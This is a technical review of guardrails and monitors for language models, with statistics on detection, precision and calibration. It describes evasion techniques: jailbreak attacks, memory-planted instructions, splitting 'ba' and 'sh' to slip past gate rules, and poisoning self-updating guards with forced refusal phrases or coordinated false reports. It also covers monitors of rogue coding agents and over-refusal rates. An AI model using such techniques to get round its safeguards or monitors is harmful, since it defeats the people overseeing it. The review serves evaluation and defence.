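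The updates may not have worked by disrupting the attacker's search, since they also helped against jailbreaks that don't use trial and error, such as a fixed role-play prompt. The benefit may instead have come from extra training, because the updated rewriter had trained on more attacks than the fixed one and was not compared with a rewriter given similar extra training before release.

Kaneko and colleagues measured the effect on harmless requests using perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to a good reference answer. For GPT-4o mini, perplexity was 6.8 with no defence, 5.7 with the fixed rewriter and 5.9 with online updates. Online updates also raised perplexity by 0.2 over the fixed rewriter on the other two models. These increases are small, but perplexity doesn't measure how many harmless requests the system refused.

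### When a wrong refusal becomes a training label

Suppose a nurse asks what dose of a painkiller is dangerous and the target model refuses. The system labels the question harmful and trains the rewriter to make such refusals more likely. The next nurse who asks is then more likely to get a refusal, which produces another wrong label.

The share of wrong labels depends on how common harmful requests are. The experiment mixed about 2,000 harmful requests with 4,000 harmless ones. Suppose the system refuses 70% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones, and count each request once. It then learns from 1,400 correct refusals and 80 wrong ones, so about 5% of the labels are wrong. If only 1% of the 6,000 requests were harmful, it would learn from 42 correct refusals and about 119 wrong ones, so 74% of the labels would be wrong. A public chatbot's traffic is probably much closer to the second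 case.

Phrase matching adds further errors. The list of refusal phrases includes "That information is not available", which could be a correct answer to a question about an old product. A successful jailbreak usually produces a reply with no refusal phrase, so the system updates after attacks it stops but not after most of those that succeed.

The main safeguard is replay. Alongside each online update, the rewriter trains on randomly chosen harmful and harmless examples from its original data, with the original rewards. If it has started to cause refusals of harmless requests too, the harmless examples earn low rewards, which train it away from doing so.

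Replay doesn't correct the wrong label, and it covers only the kinds of harmless request the developers collected. If few of those requests concern medicine, replay will do little to counteract the refusals that nurses receive. The experiment also provides little evidence of how well replay works. Removing it raised attack success on Llama 3 by 1.1 points and perplexity by 0.3, so either the rewriter drifted very little without replay or these measures don't capture the drift. A better test would send a long run of harmless requests that sound harmful and measure the false refusal rate at intervals.

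Sangfor's experience suggests that a guard trained on its own verdicts risks reinforcing its mistakes. Ming and colleagues found that a guard facing an unfamiliar threat tends to flag too much. Before training on a new style of role-play attack, theirs flagged 97.4% of the attacks but also 66.9% of harmless requests in the same style. If it had used its own verdicts as labels, it would have learned to block most role-play.

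Sangfor's staff instead confirm each threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 new examples, half of them harmless. The system trains the guard on every example that the current version gets wrong or is unsure about, plus a sample of the rest. After this training, the guard caught 97.7% of the role-play attacks and flagged 1.7% of the harmless requests.

*Membrane* (2026) also pairs each harmful request with a similar harmless one. Its guard learns both from harmful requests it allowed and from harmless ones it refused.

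### EvoDefense: rewriting the defence prompt after a bad reply

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *EvoDefense*, use a judge model's scores instead of refusals. Their system handles a request in four steps:

1. A small classifier labels the request safe or unsafe. Safe requests go straight to the target model.
2. For an unsafe request, a guard model writes a defence prompt that summarises the task, lists the risky elements and gives guidelines for the reply. The target model receives this in place of the original request.
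3. A scorer model rates the reply from 1, for full compliance with a harmful request, to 10, for a safe reply.
4. If the score is below a threshold, the guard reads its recent failures and writes a new defence prompt. The loop repeats until a reply passes or the system reaches its limit.

The paper's main results are for AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that builds a library of jailbreak strategies. On HarmBench, EvoDefense cut the attack's success rate from 29.4% to 8.4% on Gemini 3 Flash and from 43.4% to 6.2% on Llama 3 8B. Li and colleagues prepared all the attacks in this comparison against the undefended models, so the attacker could not adapt to the defence.

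These figures don't measure adaptation either. The guard's weights were frozen, it had no access to stored examples, and the loop ran only once. The results therefore show how well the guard's first defence prompt worked.

In a separate test on Llama 3 8B, running the loop a second time cut AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate from 6.2% to 1.6%, but more rounds did not lower it further. The rate was 2.8% with five rounds and 1.9% with ten. When AutoDAN-Turbo could adapt to the defended Llama model, it succeeded 7.5% of the time, compared with 40.3% without the defence. Li and colleagues did not report this test for Gemini.

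EvoDefense can also learn between releases by training on saved examples. After Li and colleagues added TAP attacks to the training data, TAP's success rate on Gemini fell from 10.3% to 3.1%. Much of the drop may be due to the classifier, which missed 16.3% of TAP attacks before the change and 1.6% after it. The loop cannot learn from an attack that the classifier labels safe, because that attack never reaches the guard or the scorer. In this test, the developers supplied the attacks and their labels, so this was ordinary retraining.

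### HARD: repairing an agent's defences from failure records

HARD, the system in *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, revises two defences for an agent: a written policy in the agent's context and a set of "gate" rules that block tool calls matching a pattern. In each round, the agent attempts a set of attack tasks, and a judge model identifies the attacks that succeeded. For each successful attack, another model decides whether the policy or the gate could best have stopped it and revises that defence.

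Whether a gate rule or a policy works better depends on the attack. In one case, a user asked the agent to list programs that run with administrator rights, which can help an attacker take over a computer. A gate rule produced after a single failure blocked the command. A version of the defence with only a policy let it through, because the policy exempted authorised audits and the user presented the request as one. In another case, the user asked for a software package that would steal cloud credentials. The new policy led the agent to refuse, but the gate rule missed the malicious code because it looked for two terms on the same line and the code spread them over several.

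HARD worked well on new tasks of the same type. When attackers had planted instructions in the agent's memory, attack success fell from 63.9% to 13.9% according to the paper's main table, though its text gives the second figure as 6.7%.

The gate rules generalised poorly to attacks spread over several turns. Over five rounds, the number of rules grew from 0 to 97, and attack success fell from 36.6% to 23.2% on the tasks used to write them, but only from 28.9% to 26.5% on held-out tasks. One held-out attack got past the rules by storing "ba" and "sh" separately and joining them to run `bash`. A policy alone cut attack success on held-out tasks to 4.8%, while the policy and gate together cut it only to 12.1%. The combination may have done worse because sending failures to the gate left the policy with fewer examples to learn from.

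In the experiments, HARD learned only from successful attacks, so blocking a harmless task never counted as a failure. When GPT-5.5 revised the defences, attack success on the memory tasks fell to 20.3%, but the score for completing the user's task during an attack also fell, from 57.8% to 7.2%. Performance on attack-free tasks was still 94.9%, so a deployer who checked only those would have missed this drop. When Zhipu's GLM-5.2 revised the defences instead, the score during attacks rose to 85.9%.

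These updates all took place on benchmark tasks that the researchers knew were attacks. On live traffic, a person or an automated system would first have to identify which sessions were attacks.

### Could users steer the updates?

An attacker could try to create wrong labels on purpose. With Kaneko and colleagues' system, someone might repeatedly ask about a shop's refund policy and tell the chatbot to end its reply with "I can't help with that issue", one of the 208 phrases. Each such reply would lead the system to label a refund question as harmful. Damping and replay might limit the effect, but Kaneko and colleagues did not test this attack.

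User reports are open to similar abuse. Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, describe a guard that turns reported mistakes into written policies and applies them to similar cases. A single false report could therefore affect many later decisions. To reduce this risk, LiSA uses a general policy only once it has enough support:

confidence = a low quantile of Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*)

Here *s* is the number of cases that support the policy and *c* the number that contradict it. The Beta distribution describes how reliable the policy might be, given those counts. Simple accuracy would give a perfect score to any policy with supporting cases and no contradictions, but the 10% quantile gives such a policy a confidence of 0.32 if it has one supporting case and 0.79 if it has nine.

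Kim and colleagues simulated wrong reports by randomly flipping 20% of the labels. LiSA's F1 fell from 0.962 to 0.917, while ReasoningBank, a memory method without this check, fell from 0.936 to 0.857. With the check removed, LiSA scored 0.854 on the same flipped labels.

A coordinated campaign of false reports is harder to handle than random errors, because ten matching false reports would raise a policy's confidence as much as ten honest ones. *Persona Guardrail* limits how many examples can come from one source, but an attacker with many accounts might evade this limit. Sangfor requires staff to confirm each threat, partly to make the system hard to poison. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, treats the safety of the evidence behind guardrail updates as an unresolved problem.

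### Auditing a defence that keeps changing

A test result applies only to the version of the defence that was tested. If a service with a million requests a day updated its defence after every five requests, it would go through 200,000 versions daily. The deployer could save copies at intervals and test each one on the same held-out requests, but harm could still occur between tests.

The system in *Persona Guardrail* never changes its active policy automatically. A new attack or a reported error starts an investigation, and whoever proposes a change cannot edit the labels or approve the proposal. The change is tested on held-out examples to determine whether it is an improvement. Variants of the same attack are kept in the same data split, so the test contains no near-copies of the examples used to write the change.

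For unlabelled traffic, a stronger model classifies each example without access to the guardrail's verdict. Independent reviewers then check the disagreements, as well as a sample of the agreements, since both models may make the same mistake.

Sangfor's system releases an update only if the guard's F1 reaches 95 out of 100 on the new threat and falls by no more than five points on any earlier one. Sangfor trains each version from the original base model, so staff can withdraw a bad update without carrying its effects into the next. The five-point limit applies to the change from the previous version, so small losses could add up over several releases. Over the six updates Ming and colleagues studied, F1 on the first threat fell only from 96.7 to 96.2.

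From April to June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. For the six studied in detail, an update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time. An update this slow can't interrupt an attacker who needs only 20 tries, but it can stop others from using the same attack for weeks.

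## What detection rates and flag rates measure

A guard's detection rate and false positive rate describe how it handles harmful and harmless items, respectively. The other common rates can change even when the guard does not, because they also depend on the target model or on the base rate, which is the share of harmful items in the traffic the guard checks.

| Rate | Depends on the target model? | Depends on the base rate? |
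|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | No | No |
| False positive rate | No | No |
| Flag rate | No | Yes |
| Precision | No | Yes |
| Accuracy | No | Yes |
| Attack success rate | Yes | No |
| False refusal rate | Yes | No |

Every detection rate and flag rate depends on the threshold and on the kind of items in the test. A guard that reads replies may also do better with one target model's writing than with another's.

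### Attack success and detection

An attack on a guarded model can fail because the guard stops it or because the target model refuses. If the guard catches a share *d* of the harmful replies that would otherwise reach the user, then

attack success with the guard = attack success without it × (1 − *d*)

*d* = 1 − (attack success with the guard / attack success without it)

In AutoDefense's main test, three agents running on LLaMA-2-13B caught about 86% of the harmful replies from GPT-3.5, the target model. Without any defence, GPT-3.5 gave harmful replies to 1,087 of the 1,950 attack attempts (55.74%). The agents stopped 932 of these replies and missed 155, or about 14%. The reported attack success rate of 7.95% is lower than this miss rate because it divides the 155 by all 1,950 attempts, including the 863 that failed without any defence.

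The difference is much larger for a weak guard. Zeng and colleagues also tested OpenAI's moderation service, which cut attack success from 55.74% to 53.79%. Subtracting 53.79% from 100% would suggest that the service caught 46% of attacks, but it actually caught about 3.5% of the harmful replies. If a target model resists 97% of attacks on its own, a guard that does nothing will appear 97% effective by the same calculation.

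The same guard can also produce very different attack success rates on different models. A guard that detects 86% of attacks leaves 7.95% successful on GPT-3.5, but it would leave about 0.4% on a model where 3% succeed without the guard. If a paper reports only the success rate with the guard in place, that figure may mostly reflect how vulnerable the target model is.

A guarded system's false refusals also include the model's own. When Cai and colleagues added Llama Guard 3 to Llama-3-8B, the system refused 13.9% of the prompts in PHTest, which sound harmful but are not. The model alone refused 7.1%. If the guarded model still made those refusals, they were about half of the system's total, and the guard wrongly blocked about 7% of the prompts that the model would have answered.

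A defence prompt doesn't flag anything, so it has no detection rate. The nearest equivalent is the relative fall in attack success, but a prompt can also make a model comply with attacks it would otherwise have refused. That may be why attack success on DeepSeek-7B rose from 59.5% to 62.1% with the PAT prefix.

### Accuracy depends on the test set

Accuracy is the share of all test items, harmful and harmless, that a system handles correctly. If *h* is the share of harmful items in the test,

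accuracy = *h* × (share of harmful items handled correctly) + (1 − *h*) × (share of harmless items handled correctly)

Zeng and colleagues report an accuracy of 92.91% for the three LLaMA-2-13B agents. The system handled 92.05% of the attacks and 93.24% of the harmless replies correctly, so

*h* = (93.24 − 92.91) / (93.24 − 92.05) = 0.28

The results for the other eight models imply the same share. That share fits a test with 1,950 attacks and 5,000 harmless checks, as the system probably checked each of the 1,000 harmless replies five times.

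The 92.05% includes the 863 attacks that failed without any defence. With no defence at all, accuracy would be (863 + 5,000) / 6,950, or 84.4%, so 92.91% is an improvement of less than 9 percentage points. Three agents running on LLaMA-2-7B, with an accuracy of 72.27%, did worse than no defence because they blocked so many harmless replies.

Accuracy becomes even less useful when harm is rare. If 1% of replies were harmful, a guard that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate, while AutoDefense would be about 93% accurate.

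### From detection rate to precision

A deployer deciding what to do with flagged items needs to know how many of the flags are right. Let *b* be the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate. Out of *N* items, *bN* are harmful and the guard flags *dbN* of them. The other (1 − *b*)*N* are harmless and the guard flags *f*(1 − *b*)*N* of those. Precision is the first group of flags divided by all flags:

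precision = *db* / [*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)]

Suppose AutoDefense checks 10,000 replies and 1% are harmful. It would flag 86 of the 100 harmful replies and, at a false positive rate of 6.76%, 669 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 86 of the 755 flags would be correct, a precision of about 11%. If 28% of the replies were harmful, as in the test set, precision would be about 83%.

The same formula is easier to use when written as odds:

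precision / (1 − precision) = (*d* / *f*) × *b* / (1 − *b*)

A flag multiplies the odds of harm by *d* / *f*. This ratio is about 13 for AutoDefense and about 17 for the GPT-4.1-mini judge in StepShield, which watches coding agents. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, a run flagged at the higher ratio still has only about a 1 in 60 chance of being harmful.

Felicia and colleagues calculated that the judge's precision would be 60% if 8.1% of runs were rogue, using detection and false positive rates from a test with equal numbers of rogue and clean runs. The table extends the calculation to other base rates and to two of their other monitors.

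| Monitor | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision at 50% rogue | At 8.1% | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini judge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 94% | 60% | 15% | 1.7% |
| o4-mini judge | 88% | 0.9% | 99% | 90% | 50% | 9% |
| Pattern rules | 86.1% | 77.8% | 53% | 9% | 1.1% | 0.1% |

The o4-mini judge misses more rogue runs than the GPT-4.1-mini judge, but its flags are far more reliable. Felicia and colleagues report its precision as 0.99, which holds only when half the runs are rogue. The judge's false positive rate is uncertain because it is based on one false alarm in 108 clean runs. If the true rate were 3% and 0.1% of runs were rogue, precision would be about 3% instead of 9%.

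The choice of base rate therefore matters as much as the choice of monitor. The 8.1% is the share of rogue runs in the benchmark's main test set (639 of 7,935). Felicia and colleagues call this conservative because agents failed at much higher rates in earlier work, including 23.9% in the ToolEmu benchmark. But safety benchmarks tend to use situations chosen to bring out failures, so an agent doing routine work for a company would probably go rogue in far fewer than 8.1% of runs.

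The 60% also relies on the judge's results from the smaller of two test sets. On the larger set, the judge caught 62% of rogue runs and flagged 36.4% of clean ones. With those rates, precision at the 8.1% base rate would be 13%.

Low precision can still be acceptable. The number of false alarms for each correct flag is

(1 − precision) / precision = *f*(1 − *b*) / *db*

AutoDefense raises about 8 false alarms for each harmful item it catches at a 1% base rate, and the GPT-4.1-mini judge raises about 59 at 0.1%. Acting on the flags is worthwhile if the benefit of stopping one harmful item outweighs the harm done by that many false alarms. Saving a production database justifies 59 two-second pauses, but it may not justify 59 cancelled jobs.

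A second guard that checks only the items flagged by the first can improve precision, because its base rate is the first guard's precision. If 0.1% of all runs are rogue, but 1.7% of those flagged by the GPT-4.1-mini judge are, a second judge with the same rates and independent errors would raise the share among flagged runs to about 23%. Requiring both judges to flag a run would reduce detection from 95% to 91%. The gain in precision would be smaller if the judges made the same mistakes.

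### AegisLLM's accuracy on hazardous questions

A system's score on a knowledge test can also be an indirect measure of its flag rate. Cai and colleagues report that AegisLLM, running on Llama-3-8B, cut accuracy on WMDP's questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to about 25%, which is what random guessing would produce on four-option questions. They describe this result as "near-complete suppression of targeted knowledge".

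AegisLLM answers flagged questions at random and passes the rest to the target model. If *s* is the share of questions flagged and *p* is the undefended model's accuracy, the expected accuracy is

accuracy = 0.25*s* + (1 − *s*)*p*

Llama-3-8B alone answered 47.2% of the cybersecurity questions correctly. The initial prompt flagged 67.1% of them, so the formula gives

0.25 × 0.671 + 0.329 × 0.472 = 32.3%

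The observed accuracy was 31.7%. The formula also works for the other subjects, where the undefended model scored 70.8% in biology and 51.0% in chemistry.

| Subject | Prompt | Questions flagged | Expected accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Initial | 67.1% | 32.3% | 31.7% |
| Cybersecurity | Optimised | 97.4% | 25.6% | 24.6% |
| Biology | Initial | 87.6% | 30.7% | 32.0% |
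| Biology | Optimised | 99.1% | 25.4% | 26.3% |
| Chemistry | Initial | 67.4% | 33.5% | 35.8% |
| Chemistry | Optimised | 97.3% | 25.7% | 27.2% |

The formula assumes that the model would answer the flagged questions as accurately as the unflagged ones, yet its predictions are off by at most 2.3 points. The accuracy figures therefore add very little information to the flag rates.

The 25% accuracy also depends on how the system answers flagged questions. If AegisLLM had refused them instead of guessing, its accuracy on cybersecurity after optimisation would have been about 1%, with no change in the model's knowledge.

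Cai and colleagues compare AegisLLM with unlearning methods, which change a model's weights so that it can no longer answer certain questions. One such method, RMU, lowered accuracy in biology from 70.8% to 28.3%. AegisLLM lowered it slightly further, to 25.4%, but its target model can still answer the questions, so anyone who gets a biology question past the guard can expect a correct answer about 71% of the time.

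The flag rates are the more useful result. AegisLLM should flag every WMDP question, so its flag rate on WMDP is a detection rate. Its flag rate on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, is a false positive rate. Both rates measure how well the guard recognises a topic in plainly worded questions, which is easier than recognising a disguised request.

Optimising the prompt for Llama 3 raised the false positive rate proportionally more than the detection rate, so if 1% of questions were hazardous, precision would fall slightly, from 12% to 11%. The optimised prompt may still be the better choice, since it misses far fewer hazardous questions.

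### What a production flag rate shows

A flag rate combines correct flags and false alarms:

flag rate = *db* + *f*(1 − *b*)

When Anthropic tested its latest classifiers on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, they flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or 500 per million. Nobody can work out the detection rate from that figure alone. These invented cases all have the same flag rate:

| Harmful exchanges per million | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Detection rate | Precision |
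|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 405 | 95% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 450 | 50 | 45% | 90% |
| 5,000 | 500 | 0 | 10% | 100% |

The flag rate sets an upper limit on false alarms. The classifiers cannot have flagged more than 500 harmless exchanges per million, however common harmful ones were. This is good evidence that they would rarely disrupt ordinary users. A flag rate is also easy to measure on live traffic because nobody has to label the exchanges.

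Cunningham and colleagues studied misses separately by having people attack the system. They counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. None of their attacks got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions.

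That works out at 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts. This figure measures how hard a weakness is to find, not the miss rate, which is the share of harmful replies that get through. The attempts include everything testers tried while searching for a weakness, and each vulnerability is a method of attack that an attacker can use repeatedly once they have found it.

The comparison is also based on very few vulnerabilities. Testers had found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the earlier input and output classifiers. At that rate, they would find an average of 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The final system may well be harder to break, but this comparison alone is fairly weak evidence of that.

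The meaning of a flag rate also depends on which stage of the system it describes. Anthropic's probe sent roughly 110 exchanges for a second check for every one the whole system flagged, so quoting the probe's rate would greatly exaggerate the effect on users.

OpenAI's recent safeguards also have several stages. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. According to NeuralTrust, a security company, a fast classifier checks every conversation for these topics, and a reasoning model then decides whether to block the reply. In two of the models, another classifier reads the internal activations and can pause a reply while a separate check runs. Topic matches, pauses and blocks would each have a different rate.

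For a monitor with two stages, the useful detection rate is the end-to-end one:

end-to-end recall = (share of harmful items that the first stage passes on) × (share of those that the second stage blocks)

If a topic classifier passed 90% of harmful conversations to the reasoning model, and the reasoning model blocked 95% of those, end-to-end recall would be 85.5%. Reporting only the 95% would leave out the harmful conversations that the classifier missed. Precision should describe the final decision to block, and it should be reported with the base rate of harmful conversations. A monitor tested mostly on attacks can have high precision in that test even if most of its flags would be wrong in ordinary use.

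A false-alarm rate can be low per exchange but much higher per user. If a system wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges at random, someone who has 600 of them in a month has about a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. In practice, false alarms probably cluster among people who often discuss sensitive subjects, such as biologists, so most users would see fewer and some would see many more.

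A monitor's chance of catching a user can also rise over several conversations. If a monitor had a 50% chance of catching each of a user's five harmful conversations, and the chances were independent, it would catch at least one of them 97% of the time. That could be enough if the provider acts against accounts, a measure NeuralTrust lists among the GPT-5.6 safeguards, but not if one successful conversation gave the attacker everything they needed. The chances wouldn't be independent if the attacker had found a method that the monitor always missed.

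### Calibration

A guard's score is calibrated if it matches the actual probability of harm. Of the items a calibrated guard scores at 0.8, about 80% should be harmful. Calibration matters when a deployer chooses a threshold to represent a specific probability, such as blocking anything with at least a 90% chance of being harmful.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured calibration on about 1,400 items from seven public benchmarks, split roughly evenly between harmful and harmless. Six general-purpose open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, had to choose whether to flag each item. Hu measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen answer.

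The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into groups by confidence, here ten groups, and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of items in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If a model were 95% confident about every item but right 75% of the time, its ECE would be 0.20. The six models' ECEs ranged from about 0.13 to 0.37, and all were overconfident.

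A simple correction, temperature scaling, divides the score's logit *z* by a number *T* before turning it into a probability:

*p* = σ(*z* / *T*)

The developer chooses *T* using a separate set of labelled items. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best value was about 9. Dividing a logit of 4.5 by 9 gives 0.5, which lowers the predicted chance of harm from 98.9% to 62%. Scaling reduced Llama's ECE from 0.368 to 0.118, and reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6 across the six models.

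Temperature scaling cannot make a guard better at telling harmful items from harmless ones, because dividing every logit by the same positive number leaves the items in the same order and doesn't move any of them across the 50% line. Llama wrongly flagged 85% of the harmless items both before and after the correction.

A model with a low overall ECE can also be poorly calibrated on harmful items, which matter most. OLMo-2-7B had one of the lowest overall ECEs, 0.127, but its ECE was 0.310 on harmful items, compared with 0.063 on harmless ones, and it missed 54% of the harmful items.

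Calibration depends on the base rate too. Suppose a guard is perfectly calibrated on a test where half the items are harmful, and it gives an item a 90% chance of being harmful, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of live traffic is harmful, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the item's odds fall to 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. A deployer can correct for this by subtracting ln(99), or about 4.6, from each logit. The correction works only if the harmful and harmless items in live traffic resemble those in the test.

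A guard's confidence can be useful even without good calibration, as long as the guard tends to be less confident when it is wrong. A deployer can then send the least certain items to human reviewers. Hu calculated that handing over the least certain half would reduce the error rate on the remaining items from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B, but only from 32.2% to 24.7% for OLMo. OLMo was confident in many of its mistakes, so reviewers would never see them.

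### Which harmless items a guard flags

An average false positive rate doesn't show whose text is wrongly flagged. ToxiGen, one of Hu's seven benchmarks, contains statements about social groups, including harmless ones that merely mention someone's identity. Llama and Mistral both flagged an example in which a person describes coming out to their parents as hard but freeing.

| Model | Harmless flagged, all benchmarks | Harmful missed, all benchmarks | Harmless flagged, ToxiGen | Harmful missed, ToxiGen |
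|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 94% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 61% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 33% | 2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 1% | 72% |

OLMo flagged only 1% of ToxiGen's harmless statements, but it also missed most of the hateful ones. One statement it missed, which contains no slur, was that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. Gemma and Mistral both flagged it. OLMo's low false positive rate on this benchmark mostly reflects how rarely it flagged anything.

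A service's overall false positive rate can hide a problem like Mistral's if few of its posts are about identity. Suppose such posts make up 2% of harmless traffic and a guard wrongly flags 60% of them, along with 1% of everything else. The overall false positive rate of 2.2% might seem acceptable, even though the guard would block most posts people write about their own identity. Hu doesn't break down the errors by group or dialect, so the results don't show which groups would be worst affected.

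Dedicated guards raised fewer false alarms than the general models, which flagged an average of 33% of harmless items on the six benchmarks used for this comparison. Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.8% of harmless items and missed 34.5% of harmful ones. ShieldGemma, a guard from Google, flagged 3.8% and missed 50.2%, but its policy covers only four types of harm, so many of its misses were of kinds it was not built to detect. WildGuard had a better balance, flagging 13.1% of harmless items and missing 10.9% of harmful ones, though its training data overlapped with one of the benchmarks.

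The general models' rates also depended on how Hu asked the question. The original prompt used "A" for flagging and "B" for not flagging. Swapping the letters cut Llama's false positive rate on XSTest from 97% to 33%. On a set of moral judgements, the swap raised the share of harmless items OLMo flagged from 3% to 73% and cut the share of harmful items it missed from 80% to 2%. These rates apply to a model used with a particular prompt, so a deployer who changes the prompt has to measure them again.

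To compare the models, Hu combines both kinds of error into one cost:

cost = (1 − *b*) × *f* + *b* × *λ* × (1 − *d*)

Here *λ* is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. OLMo has the lowest cost of the six models when *λ* = 1 and no more than 5% of the content is harmful, but the comparison leaves out the option of having no guard. At a base rate of 1%, OLMo's cost is 0.102, while the cost of flagging nothing is 0.010. OLMo becomes worth using at that base rate only if *λ* is at least 21, because it raises about 21 false alarms for each harmful item it catches.

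## How to test whether a reported rate will hold

A published rate describes one guard at one setting on one set of test items. Whether it will hold in use depends on who judged the results, how many items were tested, how closely those items resemble real traffic, and whether the attackers could respond to the defence. Small studies are useful for seeing how a rate can fail on these points, because a reader can check every result.

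### A search over 48 guardrail settings

In December 2025, Abdulkadir looked for the best guardrail for Mistral-7B-Instruct by testing every combination of system prompt and output filter. The prompt could include or omit each of four safety snippets, which makes 16 prompts. The filter could be off, mild or strict. The mild filter replaced any reply that a classifier scored at 0.5 or more with a stock refusal, and the strict filter did so only at 0.8 or more. Abdulkadir tested each of the 48 settings on 50 requests for malware, 50 jailbreaks and 50 harmless questions.

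These are the results without any safety snippets:

| Filter | Malware attacks counted as successful | Jailbreaks counted as successful | Harmless questions whose reply the classifier called harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 21 of 50 |
| Mild | 22 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| Strict | 19 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 16 of 50 |

The paper highlights the strict filter's effect on malware, a fall from 48% to 38%. But the filter labelled "mild" is the stricter of the two, so it could not have let through more harmful replies if both had screened the same ones. It appeared to do worse here because Mistral wrote new replies for each setting, and the replies varied by chance.

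The standard error of the difference shows how much chance could matter:

SE = √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂] = √[0.48 × 0.52/50 + 0.38 × 0.62/50] = 0.099

95% interval = 0.10 ± 1.96 × 0.099, or about −9 to 29 percentage points

The result is therefore compatible with a filter that stops more than half of the successful attacks and with one that stops none.

This formula treats the two sets of prompts as unrelated. Abdulkadir used the same 50 prompts both times, so a paired test, which counts only the prompts whose outcome changed, could be more precise. The paper doesn't report how many changed, but in the most favourable case, five attacks went from success to failure and none went the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all five would go the same way one time in 16.

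The other settings give a better idea of the filters' effects, which are small. Averaged over the system prompts, malware success was about 50% with no filter, 47% with the strict filter and 44% with the mild one. The highlighted 38% was the strict filter's best result. With safety snippets added, its results ranged from 42% to 54%. Picking the best of many noisy results exaggerates a filter's effect, just as it inflates an optimised prompt's validation score.

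A study would need about 380 prompts per setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 48% to 38%. Abdulkadir also tried Optuna, a program that uses earlier results to choose which settings to test next. It tested 24 settings on only 10 prompts of each kind, so a single reply could change a success rate by 10 points. Abdulkadir then retested the best five on all 50 prompts, and they roughly matched the best settings from the full search. However, if most of the differences between settings are noise, a search has little to find.

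A guard that makes no mistakes on *n* independent test items could still have a true error rate as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For example, a guard that catches all 50 attacks in a test might miss 6% of similar ones. To show that a guard flags fewer than 0.05% of harmless requests, a tester would need about 6,000 harmless requests without a false alarm.

### When the filter also judges the results

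Abdulkadir's study used the same classifier to block replies and to judge which attacks had succeeded. If the classifier failed to recognise some type of malware, the filter would let it through and the study would count the reply as safe. Abdulkadir lists this among the study's limitations.

The mild filter's results may also be inconsistent with how it worked. It replaced every reply that the classifier scored at 0.5 or more. If the classifier used the same cut-off when judging the results, which the paper doesn't specify, none of the remaining replies should have counted as harmful, and malware success should have been 0% rather than 44%.

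The most likely explanation is that the classifier scores the request and the reply together. After a block, it would have scored a request for malware followed by a refusal, and the request alone may have been enough for a high score. If so, many of the 22 "successful" attacks ended in a refusal. The jailbreak results fit this explanation. With the mild filter, 45 of the 50 jailbreaks counted as successful under 14 of the 16 system prompts, and 44 did under the other two. The counts should vary more if the classifier was scoring the model's own replies, which change with the system prompt, than if it was mostly scoring the same stock refusal. A lower cut-off for judging could also explain part of the 44%, and someone would have to read the saved replies to find out.

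The figures for harmless questions are misleading too. With the mild filter, the share of replies that the classifier called harmful fell from 42% to 22%. If the cut-off was 0.5 throughout, this happened because the filter refused about 21 of the 50 harmless questions, which made the system less useful.

A separate judge avoids the shared blind spot, though different models can still make the same mistakes, as Kohli's panel did. The judge needs to be checked against human judgments. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested models and guards on 1,100 dangerous medical questions about topics such as overdoses and covert poisoning. GPT-5-mini judged the replies. On 200 replies that two people had also labelled, it agreed with the human labels on whether a reply was unsafe 91% of the time.

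The judge is accurate enough to show that a model with 62% unsafe replies is worse than one with 2%, but may not be accurate enough to measure rare failures. According to the judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe replies to 1.6% of the questions. If the judge was wrong about 9% of that model's replies, it made more mistakes than it reported unsafe replies. To measure a rate this low, people should read every reply the judge calls unsafe and a sample of the rest.

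### Attacks and sources the guard has not seen

Developers often test a guard on examples they set aside from the training data, which come from the same collections as the ones it learned from. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this matters using 18 datasets with 105,000 items in total, including jailbreaks, prompt injections and ordinary text such as office emails.

Fomin trained a linear probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and tested it in two ways. Ordinary cross-validation mixes all the datasets together, trains on four-fifths of the items and tests on the rest. Leave-one-dataset-out testing keeps a whole dataset out of training:

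result for dataset *i* = performance on dataset *i* of a classifier trained on every dataset except *i*

AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one. It was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets held out, so the probe ranked 0.4% of pairs wrongly in the first test and 8.8% in the second.

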